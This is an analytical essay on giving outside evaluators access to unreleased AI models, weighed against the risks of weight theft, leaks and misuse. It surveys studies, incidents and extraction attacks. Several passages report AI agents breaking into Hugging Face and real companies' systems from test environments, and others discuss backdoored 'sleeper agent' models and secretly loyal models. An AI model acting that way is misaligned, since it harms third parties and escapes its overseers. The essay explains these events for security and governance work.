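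The hardware has known weaknesses. Some attacks infer secrets from outside the protected area by measuring how long a calculation takes, how much power it draws or which parts of memory it uses. Hurel and colleagues rate these side-channel attacks as a medium risk for theft when someone has access to the machines that run the model. Other attacks exploit mistakes in the chip's design or built-in software. Manufacturers can often fix these mistakes with an update, but machines remain exposed until somebody installs it. In the worst case, an attacker extracts a chip's secret signing key and can then forge attestations to get the key server to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

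Physical possession makes many of these attacks easier. Someone who has the machine can attach instruments to its circuits, and chip makers often exclude such attacks from their security guarantees. The same technology therefore protects weights much better in a developer's guarded data centre than in a foreign agency's. An attacker at the developer's site has to get past both the building's security and the chip's, whereas a developer that sends an encrypted copy of the weights to the agency relies on the chip alone. This is better than an ordinary weight transfer, but the weights no longer really stay in one place.

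Charnock and colleagues also say that these tools must probably become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, a common form of trusted execution environment, still required all parties to be online at the same time. For now, the hardware looks most useful as an extra layer on top of the ordinary controls in the evaluator's session, and developers should not grant access that would be reckless without it.

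### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues' study, published with RUSI in May 2026, is the fullest attempt to match types of access to types of risk. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists, officials and staff of frontier laboratories. They produced a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier but is not the main way to carry it out. A low rating means the access contributes only in a limited or indirect way.

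The ratings for the three types of access that matter most here are:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding a similar model from knowledge of the original | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting round its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
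| Using it to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts permission | Medium | Not rated | High |

The medium rating for querying partly reflects the study's broad definition of theft, which includes distillation. But querying can also expose some of the weights. The matrix cites work in which researchers stole part of a production language model through its API. The stolen part was not a working copy of the model, and the study describes no case in which someone obtained all of a frontier model's weights by querying it. The high rating for reading internals refers to copying the weights directly.

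The matrix also gives that high rating both to an evaluator who can download every weight and to one whose program returns a single score per prompt, because both count as reading internals. It rates the type of access and not the controls around it, so it's best read as a list of what a developer has to guard against before granting that access.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, mainly because it allows tampering. Someone with this access could plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave later, or remove its safety controls for every subsequent user. A developer can avoid much of this risk by giving the evaluator a separate copy on the developer's own servers and deleting it after the tests. The evaluator's changes then never reach the model that customers will use. She could still turn the copy into a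 more dangerous tool while her access lasts, so the developer has to watch those sessions more closely than any others.

The study then sets out technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. Against theft, the technical controls include trusted execution environments, confidential inference, watermarks in the model's output, and workspaces that block data exports. The procedural controls include screening staff and reviewing session logs, and the contractual ones protect intellectual property and require evaluators to destroy data. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls, and they share all the contractual and nearly all the procedural ones with evaluators.

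How useful these controls are depends on the attacker. A contract may deter an evaluation firm that wants more business, and it lets the developer sue the firm for a breach. But it doesn't bind a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the firm's login. Technical limits apply to whoever is using the account, so a developer worried about spies should spend most of its effort on them.

The ratings are based on expert judgement rather than counts of actual breaches, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their real-world examples come from outside third-party evaluation. They also did not test the controls by having anyone try to break them. They ask developers and evaluators to collect data on which threats occur and which safeguards work, which would be more valuable than more workshops.

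Google, which develops frontier models that outside evaluators test, gave the project financial support. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Any bias could run in either direction, because a developer might want strict conditions for evaluators but might also want to show that outside testing is manageable. The study does not cover government regulators or law enforcement, so it offers little guidance on an agency that has legal powers and may refuse a developer's terms.

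### Two rivals test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic are direct competitors, but they have already given each other limited access to their models. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies worked through public developer APIs, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have blocked the other's tests.

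The access was fairly shallow, but it produced useful results. Anthropic used an automated auditor to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, including for help planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts. Each company learned something about its own models from a competitor that never had the weights.

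The access was not quite equal. OpenAI published extracts from Claude's reasoning, but Bowman and colleagues could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text. They also had to leave out o3-pro because it did not work with the API their tools best supported. A rival that tests through an interface can examine only what the model's owner chooses to expose.

Every model in the exercise was already public, and OpenAI's GPT-5, then unreleased, was not included. A competitor could have queried the same models through an ordinary account, so the exercise added very little to the risk of theft. The main new exposure was the relaxed filters. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can find faults in each other's models through an API, but weak evidence that they could safely share an unreleased model, which would also give the rival an early look at an upcoming launch.

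Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in a dispute over its terms of service, according to Techzine (2025). Both companies said the decision was unrelated to the tests. Anthropic could end the access because the weights had never left its control. If the companies had exchanged copies of their models, Anthropic would have had to ask OpenAI to delete the weights and trust that it had done so.

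## The case that a small circle is itself a danger

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can cut off any outside user who breaks the rules, but nobody outside the company can cut off the developer. Some people fear what a few insiders could do with a powerful model that nobody else can use, so they want more parties to have access to unreleased models.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems more capable than people could do much of these people's work. The heads of an AI company or a government might use exclusive access to such a system for hacking, weapons design or strategy, or train it to be secretly loyal to them.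 As part of the remedy, Davidson and colleagues propose sharing frontier systems with several independent parties.

This harm differs from weight theft, unauthorised use and distillation because the people at the top have permission to use the model or can give it to themselves. RAND's caps on access to weights would not prevent it. A company could let only 20 people copy the weights and still allow one executive to run thousands of copies of the model for purposes nobody reviews. More outsiders could use the model without breaching such caps, and *AI-Enabled Coups* itself recommends strong information security.

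Others reach similar conclusions without predicting a coup. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards should cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) treat a company's own staff as one of several groups with access, and complain that research has concentrated on access for the public. They warn that too much restriction could centralise decisions about advanced AI and delay safety research, but also that careless access could spread unsafe models worldwide.

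### Staff already have deeper access than auditors

One argument for admitting auditors is that a developer should compare the risk they add with the risk it already accepts from its own employees. Some employees certainly have deeper access, because researchers work with a model's internals to build it, while outside evaluators have mostly had shallow access.

Developers disclose little about how many employees can reach a model's weights. Apollo Research says that access to powerful systems inside AI companies ranges from everybody to a few teams or executives, but this describes who can use a model, not who can reach its weights. In its account of the protections it introduced in May 2025, Anthropic mentions more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. A fuller Anthropic report also describes limits on how much data can leave its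 systems. These controls should make it hard for one employee to take the model, but no leading developer appears to publish how many pairs of employees could do it together.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. Shortly before the new protections took effect, Anthropic revised the policy so that its security standard did not cover insiders who had access to systems that process model weights, or who could request it for a limited time. It classed these people as a "sophisticated" insider risk. The standard covered only "basic" insider risk, from people with no such access. Anthropic called the change minor. It did not say how many people were excluded, and they may have included staff at the cloud companies that host its models.

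The two-person rule would still apply to the excluded insiders, so the weights kept some protection. But Anthropic was willing to declare its standard met while leaving out people with much deeper access than an evaluator who sends prompts. Google's disclosures also suggest limited protection against insiders. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, quotes the Gemini 2.5 model card as saying that Google had aligned the model with RAND's SL2, one level below the first that is meant to stop insiders.

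Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 employees each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a weight theft. The chance of at least one theft is then 9.5%. Adding ten remote evaluators, at the 0.01% each assumed earlier, raises it to 9.6%. Adding instead ten outside parties that each hold a copy, with a 1% chance of losing it, raises it to 18.2%.

The security side can fairly answer that an existing 9.5% risk doesn't justify adding to it. If the developer cut the 100 employees to 20, the risk would fall to about 2%, and the ten evaluators would still add about a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit of their access has to justify that added risk, however large the risk from employees is. Employees have also passed the developer's checks and mostly want the company to succeed, so a typical employee may be less likely to steal than an outsider with the same access.

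The comparison is more useful for deciding what to fix first. In this example, removing 80 employees' access reduces the risk roughly 80 times as much as excluding the ten evaluators. A developer that turns evaluators away for fear of weight theft but has never shortened its own access lists probably has its priorities wrong.

### What outsiders have found

An insider who steals or sabotages a model has a strong reason to hide it, and managers may not want to publicise a breach. Hurel and colleagues say that the pace of development and commercial pressure may also leave well-intentioned developers with blind spots.

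Outsiders have found security failings at AI developers. AI Frontiers reports that in January 2025 security researchers found a way into databases belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Later that year, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI said that the US government's testing centre had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used them to control the systems the agent was working on. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

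These cases show that developers miss serious problems, but they are fairly weak evidence for letting more people use unreleased models. The researchers who found DeepSeek's databases needed no special access, and Hugging Face was the victim of the attack. The government testers had OpenAI's cooperation, but the flaws they found were in a product, not in how OpenAI guards its weights. There appears to be no public case of an invited model evaluator discovering that somebody had stolen a developer's weights or easily could.

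Outside evaluators are not usually asked to look for theft. Hurel and colleagues summarise the three jobs that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives them: confirming that the developer's evaluations are sound, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and adding to its capacity. None of these involves checking the security of the servers. Someone investigating theft would want to know who can reach the weights, see logs of the data leaving the servers, and perhaps attempt a break-in, all of which can be done without prompting the model. The argument that outsiders can catch theft therefore supports security audits much better than it supports wider use of the model. Security audits carry a risk of their own, because a written list of a developer's weaknesses would be very useful to a spy.

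Sabotage is harder to find without direct access to the model. AI Frontiers cites 2024 research on "sleeper agent" models, which passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions, and a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. An evaluator who can only send prompts will probably miss such a trigger unless she happens to guess it. To look for a secret loyalty, she would want to examine the model's internals and training data.

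This is probably the best security reason for admitting outsiders, and it requires the deepest access. Running her analysis on the developer's own servers would help protect the weights, but not the training methods she learned about.

Some outside checks need no access to the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, 2026) proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would assess the means, motive and opportunity for both AI misbehaviour and insider threats. IAPS, the policy institute that published the proposal, says the details on insider threats are mainly for confidential submission to regulators. A regulator could then ask how many employees can reach the weights, and the developer would not have to publish the answer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo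 and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies could offer governments more information about internal systems in return for help with security.

For now, a developer's legal duty to report incidents depends on where it operates. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, and mentions doubts about whether American state laws could handle such events. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that regulatory frameworks vary widely in whether they cover internal use, and that unclear wording could leave internal systems uncovered.

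### Who gains from a strict rule

A developer has commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself. If the model speeds up research, selling access would help competitors catch up. AI Frontiers gives the example of "Gemini for Google", an internal coding assistant trained on Google's private data. Kembery and colleagues doubt that companies have the incentives to govern access responsibly, especially when doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders. A developer that cites security to keep auditors out may really be protecting its lead or avoiding an embarrassing result.

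Security measures also differ in whom they burden. Turning away an auditor barely inconveniences the developer, but isolating its networks slows down its own researchers. AI Frontiers argues that companies underinvest in measures like network isolation because they are expensive and a less careful rival may get ahead. A self-interested developer would therefore probably be strict with outsiders and lax with itself. That pattern would be much better evidence of bad faith than the fact that a rule benefits the developer.

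An objection can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because of its hacking ability, the announcement was also good publicity. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, acknowledges that some people doubted the danger, but observes that firms working with Anthropic to fix the software flaws Mythos found, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, seemed to think it was real. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, though Anthropic had played up its lead over other models. On this evidence, Anthropic's claim was largely correct but somewhat inflated, which would have been harder to judge if no outside firm had been involved.

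The same approach works for a refusal to admit evaluators. A developer that fears they will steal the weights has good reason not to send them a copy, but little reason to refuse a supervised test on its own laptop. If it gives paying customers early access on easier terms than auditors, security is unlikely to be its main reason for keeping auditors out. Ball says that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, so a developer could hardly reject an auditor for nationality alone. The American government was consistent about nationality in June 2026, when its export directive on two Anthropic models covered the company's own foreign employees.

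Many refusals may come from uncertainty about the risks rather than self-interest. Hurel and colleagues describe the risks of outside access as "poorly mapped", which leads developers to restrict it out of caution. An independent check on the rules would help with either problem. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for extending, withdrawing or refusing access, and Ball wants private bodies to do much of the work of verifying safety claims. Either measure would let an evaluator contest a particular refusal without obliging the developer to admit everyone who applies.

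### Outside bodies have weaknesses too

Outside bodies may be worse at security than the developer they are supposed to check. According to AI Frontiers, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. The leak created a risk of unauthorised use, but it was not a theft of weights. Leicht's *Locked Down* mentions that Anthropic's systems launched cyberattacks from inside the testing environments of the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-resourced evaluators. Outsiders aren't alone in failing to contain models, since OpenAI's own test environment also failed in July 2026.

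In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney think even the industry's security is probably inadequate against sophisticated attackers such as nation states. A small evaluation firm is unlikely to do better, which is another reason to keep its tests on the developer's machines.

Giving a government access may not spread power very far either. Leicht accepts that the national security risks are real, but fears that the response will put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees. He wants security measures that also distribute some of the power. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House kept its framework for vetting new models secret in 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists who has access to that framework among the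 open questions. An agency that uses a model in secret could abuse it much as a company's executives could. For preventing a coup, the number of independent bodies with access therefore matters more than whether the state has access.

Even several independent bodies would be a limited check if they could only send prompts. They would learn what the model can do, but to notice executives misusing it they would also need records of how people inside the company use it. The developer can close outsiders' accounts at any time, which is much of what makes remote access safe, but executives who intended to abuse a model would presumably close those accounts first. A legal right to continued access would make that harder, as would a duty to tell a regulator whenever access ends.

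## What past leaks and thefts show

So far the argument over outside access has rested mostly on expert judgement and made-up figures. Actual leaks and thefts are a partial check on both. No public report as of December 2026 appears to describe anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model from its developer's own systems. The known losses are of other kinds, and many did not involve an outside tester or partner.

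### Weights that developers handed out

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers in universities, government and industry. They applied individually and agreed to use the models only for non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the link used BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

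Meta completely lost control of the weights. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops, and Meta's licence had little practical effect on them. Meta has not said publicly who posted the files. Presumably it was someone Meta had approved, or someone who got the files from an approved researcher.

Screening applicants individually gives little protection when there are many of them, because the small risk from each one adds up. Meta could have prevented the leak by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving researchers logins. That would have significantly limited research in 2023, because many researchers wanted to study the models' internals and leading developers did not offer interfaces that allowed this.

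LLaMA was unusually exposed, since Meta wanted people to study it widely and released its successor, Llama 2, to the public that July. A model from the French company Mistral leaked after being shared with far fewer parties. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded an unfamiliar language model to Hugging Face, where developers post models for others to download, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X on January 31 and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

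Mensch said this was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. He also said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", so the company may not have guarded it closely. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised (its weights were stored less precisely to save space).

The weights leaked here too, though in compressed form and after Mistral had moved on to better models. Mistral had given copies to only a few customers, but an employee of one of them posted the file, even though the customer had little to gain from this as a business. A developer that counts only the organisations with access, and not the people inside them, will underestimate its risk of a leak. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the copy, but it could not undo the leak. Running the model on Mistral's own servers would have prevented it.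 Mistral opened a hosted service in December 2023, apparently after it had given out copies.

These are probably the two models that RAND had in mind when it described leading models as irreversibly leaked. In both cases the weights leaked from a recipient's copy, as the earlier comparison between copies and remote access would predict. But neither leak seems to have required hacking, so they are weak evidence about how well a careful government agency could guard a copy against spies.

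### Logins in the wrong hands

In November 2024, outside testers also chose to leak access to Sora, OpenAI's then unreleased video generator. They were artists who thought OpenAI was exploiting them for unpaid work and publicity, and they put up a public web page that made videos through their own access. OpenAI suspended the testers' access about three hours later. Visitors kept the videos they had made, but nobody got the model, because it was on OpenAI's own servers. A low limit on each tester's requests would have reduced the unauthorised use even further.

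A more serious case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let its named partners and about 40 other organisations use the model to fix software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The group gathers information on unreleased models and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

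The group that gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos seems to have exploited several weaknesses. Hackers had earlier stolen about four terabytes of data from Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models. They got in through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The stolen data showed how Anthropic named its models and where it put them online, which let the group guess the address of Mythos. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used this person's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. An address alone should not be enough to get into a restricted service, so the group probably used the credentials to log in and the guessed address to request Mythos.

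The group had access to Mythos for at least two weeks. It reportedly kept to harmless tasks such as building simple websites, which Tom's Hardware suggests was to avoid Anthropic's notice. Bloomberg's source said the group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. None of the published accounts mentions weights being stolen or leaked.

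A report of "no evidence" at the start of an investigation is weaker than a finding that nothing happened. Jungco described the investigation as still open and the full scope of the access as unclear in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic does not appear to have published final findings, so the public has only the company's early statement and the account of people who were breaking its rules.

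David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people across the partner companies could probably use the model and that each additional person made a leak more likely. Adding people does generally raise the risk, at least of unauthorised use, but this leak came through a contractor and apparently not from one of the partners. AI companies commonly hire contractors to test models, so the contractor's login might have worked just as well if Anthropic had turned away every Glasswing partner.

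The incident still counts against outside access, broadly defined, because a contractor is an outside party. Lindner went further and inferred that if an online forum could breach the model, China must already have done so. A foreign intelligence service could have recruited such a contractor, but the hobbyists' access is no evidence that a state got in.

Anthropic could probably have prevented the access by limiting each account to specific models. The contractor's login would then not have worked for Mythos, even with the right address. A hardware security key would have helped much less, since a contractor who wants to share access can press the button himself. Monitoring should also have raised an alarm when an account with no role in Glasswing began to query the model. The company said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that journalists learned of the access before the company's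 own systems detected it.

The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that in July 2025 a US government employee published a program on the code-sharing site GitHub with an xAI API key still in it. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. Anyone who copied this one could query at least 52 of xAI's models but could not download their weights. Krebs reported that the key still worked after the employee took the program down. It is not publicly known whether a stranger ever used it.

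Keys that expire after a few hours or work only from one agency's network would have limited the damage. xAI needed such limits for its own staff too. Two months earlier, Krebs had reported that an xAI employee had left a similar key on GitHub, where it exposed about 60 private models, including some made for SpaceX and Tesla. Giving a government user access created one more chance for the same mistake.

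Outside testing can also cause harm without any theft or leak of the model. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that misconfigured tests at an outside evaluator let Anthropic's models reach the internet and break into real companies' systems in 2026. The testers had permission to use the models, and nobody obtained a copy. A test network with no route to the internet would have protected the companies that the models attacked, but stricter control of the weights would not have.

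### Losses without an outside tester or partner

Hackers have taken weights directly from a developer at least once. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, and its image models were soon circulating online. NovelAI was much less well defended than a frontier laboratory, and its models were worth far less. But the theft involved no evaluator. It probably would have been prevented by keeping the weights off systems built for sharing code, which RAND recommends even at its lower security levels.

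The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved technical secrets, not weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had permission to read the documents he took. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The indictment says he pasted the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

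Google caught him only in December 2023, after he uploaded more files. By then he had founded a company in China. Prosecutors alleged that while he was there promoting the company, an intern used his identity card to make it look as if he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer had told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced him on the trade-secret counts to one day less than 12 months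 in prison and two years of supervised release. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

An outside evaluator would have had no reason to see any of these files. Even AL3, the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues describe, covers information about a model and not the design of the data centre. Google would have done better to block uploads to personal accounts and to look for copied text as well as copied files. The sentence of a year in prison also suggests that prosecution is a modest deterrent, since it may not put off someone who expects a foreign buyer to make him rich.

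In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems that housed the models. How the hacker got in is not public, so it is hard to say what would have prevented the intrusion. Splitting research discussions into compartments, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for training methods, would at least have limited what one breach revealed.

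In a similar case in October 2026, outside researchers used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). The exposed data included Slack messages, meeting notes and pay details, according to AiSeek's news summary, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said the researchers did not reach its source code, its weights or customers' messages to Claude. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reported that Anthropic closed the access the same day and switched off the software.

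If Anthropic's account is right, an intruder could get deep into its office systems without reaching the weights. This is encouraging, but the researchers may never have tried to get the weights, so the incident is a weak test of the defences around them. It also shows again how much a company depends on its suppliers. A developer that turned away every evaluator would still have software vendors, and probably firms like Mercor that handle its training data.

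Keeping evaluators out would not have prevented any of these losses. That doesn't mean an evaluator is safer than an employee with the same access. Developers have many more employees than evaluators and give them much more access, so employees would probably cause more of the known incidents even if evaluators were riskier at the same level of access.

### What the record cannot show

The absence of a known theft from a frontier developer is weaker evidence than it seems. Take five leading developers over the four years from 2023 to 2026, and suppose that each had an independent 10% chance per year of losing its weights to a thief. The chance that all five would get through the whole period without a theft is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Thefts that stay secret make a clean record much more likely:

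| Share of thefts that become public | Chance of a clean public record, if the yearly risk is 10% |
|---|---|
| All | 12% |
| Half | 36% |
| One in ten | 82% |

Most developers would find a 10% yearly risk alarming, and the public record cannot rule it out. The last row may be the most realistic for attacks by leading states, because RAND's interviewees said few of these ever come to light.

Theft of a file is also easy to miss because the original stays where it was. The developer finds out only if its logs record the transfer or the thief does something visible. In many of the known cases, the people responsible made little effort to hide. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the files publicly, the Sora testers wanted publicity, and the Mythos group gave a journalist a demonstration. Because a spy would do none of these things, the record includes many enthusiasts and careless people but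 may be missing the attackers that RAND's highest security levels are designed to stop.

Developers also have a good deal of discretion over what they disclose. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the Times, OpenAI's executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no links to a foreign government. That may have been a fair judgement, but outsiders could not examine it until more than a year later. Without the newspaper's report, the public might still not know about the intrusion.

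In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to obtain their weights. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights are known, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies. Full answers would be better evidence than anything now public, especially if they covered failed attempts, which would show how attackers try to break in.

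Stock market rules may also lead companies to disclose more thefts and leaks. Anthropic warns in its filing for a share sale that state-backed hackers, insiders and people hired under false identities could access its proprietary data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list all kinds of risks in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that a theft has happened. Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. However, the company itself decides whether an incident is material, and it cannot report a theft it has not noticed.

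Despite these gaps, the known cases fit the view that depth of access matters more than the number of parties with access. When outsiders leaked weights, they already had a copy on their own machines, and no known misuse of a remote login has led to the loss of a model's weights. The record is much less reassuring about unauthorised use. Artists and a contractor let other people use unreleased models, and a government employee's exposed key would have let strangers use them too. Nearly all the preventive measures in the table below are ordinary ones that developers could have applied at the time.

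| Case | Who had access, and in what form | What escaped | Were weights lost? | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Hackers, through the company's code repositories | Source code and image models | Yes | Keeping weights off code-sharing systems |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A hacker, through the internal messaging system | Details of how OpenAI designed its technology | No | Unclear; compartments would have limited the loss |
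| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers, with their own copies | The complete models | Yes | Remote access instead of copies |
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee, with permission to read the files | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | No | Blocking uploads to personal accounts |
| Mistral, 2024 | An early-access customer's employee, with a copy | A compressed version of an old model | Yes | Remote access instead of copies |
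| OpenAI's Sora, 2024 | Artists testing the model remotely | About three hours of public use | No | Low limits on each tester's requests |
| xAI, 2025 | A US government employee, with an API key | A working key to at least 52 models | No | Short-lived keys tied to one network |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | An online group, through a contractor's login | At least two weeks of use | None reported | Permission for each model separately, and alerts on unexpected accounts |
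| Anthropic, October 2026 | Outside researchers, through third-party business software | Sales, personnel and IT data | No, according to Anthropic | Tighter limits on what the software could reach |

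## What can escape through remote access

Remote access would have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, but a model's answers still carry some information about it. An outsider can try to work out the weights from the answers, or use the answers to train another model. An attacker who has broken into the developer's servers can also hide pieces of the weights in the answers the servers send out.

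### Working back from answers to weights

Researchers have recovered a small share of the weights of some commercial models by querying them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This is the theft that the RUSI matrix cites.

The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has h numbers, the layer is a table W with one row per token and h columns, and the scores for a prompt are:

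scores = W × (internal list for that prompt)

Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h columns. Because the vocabulary is much longer than the internal list, once an attacker has scores for more than h prompts, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find h, the width of the model, by seeing when this starts. The attacker can also recover W from the scores, but with its columns mixed together in a way that cannot be fully undone.

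OpenAI's interface showed users only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let them raise or lower any token's score, a feature called logit bias. By combining the two, Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the remaining scores. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800 in queries. They estimated that extracting the full last layers of those two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI had approved the work and confirmed the results, and the researchers deleted the extracted data.

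OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing any query that uses both log-probabilities and logit bias, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both.

One layer is far from a working copy of a model. In the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights, the last layer is a table of 32,000 tokens by 8,192 columns. It holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The method also depends on the last layer being a simple multiplication. The layers beneath it include more complex steps, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extract them. Nobody appears to have publicly reported extracting these deeper layers from any frontier model since.

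Evaluators with grey-box access may want the log-probabilities that the attack used. A developer can usually provide them safely by leaving out logit bias and limiting the number of queries. Extracting ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries, which would take more than five years at 10,000 a day. Learning only its width took up to two million, which would take about 200 days at the same rate. The width is a detail of the architecture, so even a successful attack of this kind would mostly reveal a training secret.

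### What distillation copies

Distillation, or training another model on the answers, is a much more practical way to use them. Distillers write prompts that require a skill they want their own model to learn, such as fixing faulty code. They can also ask the stronger model to grade their model's attempts and use the grades to train it.

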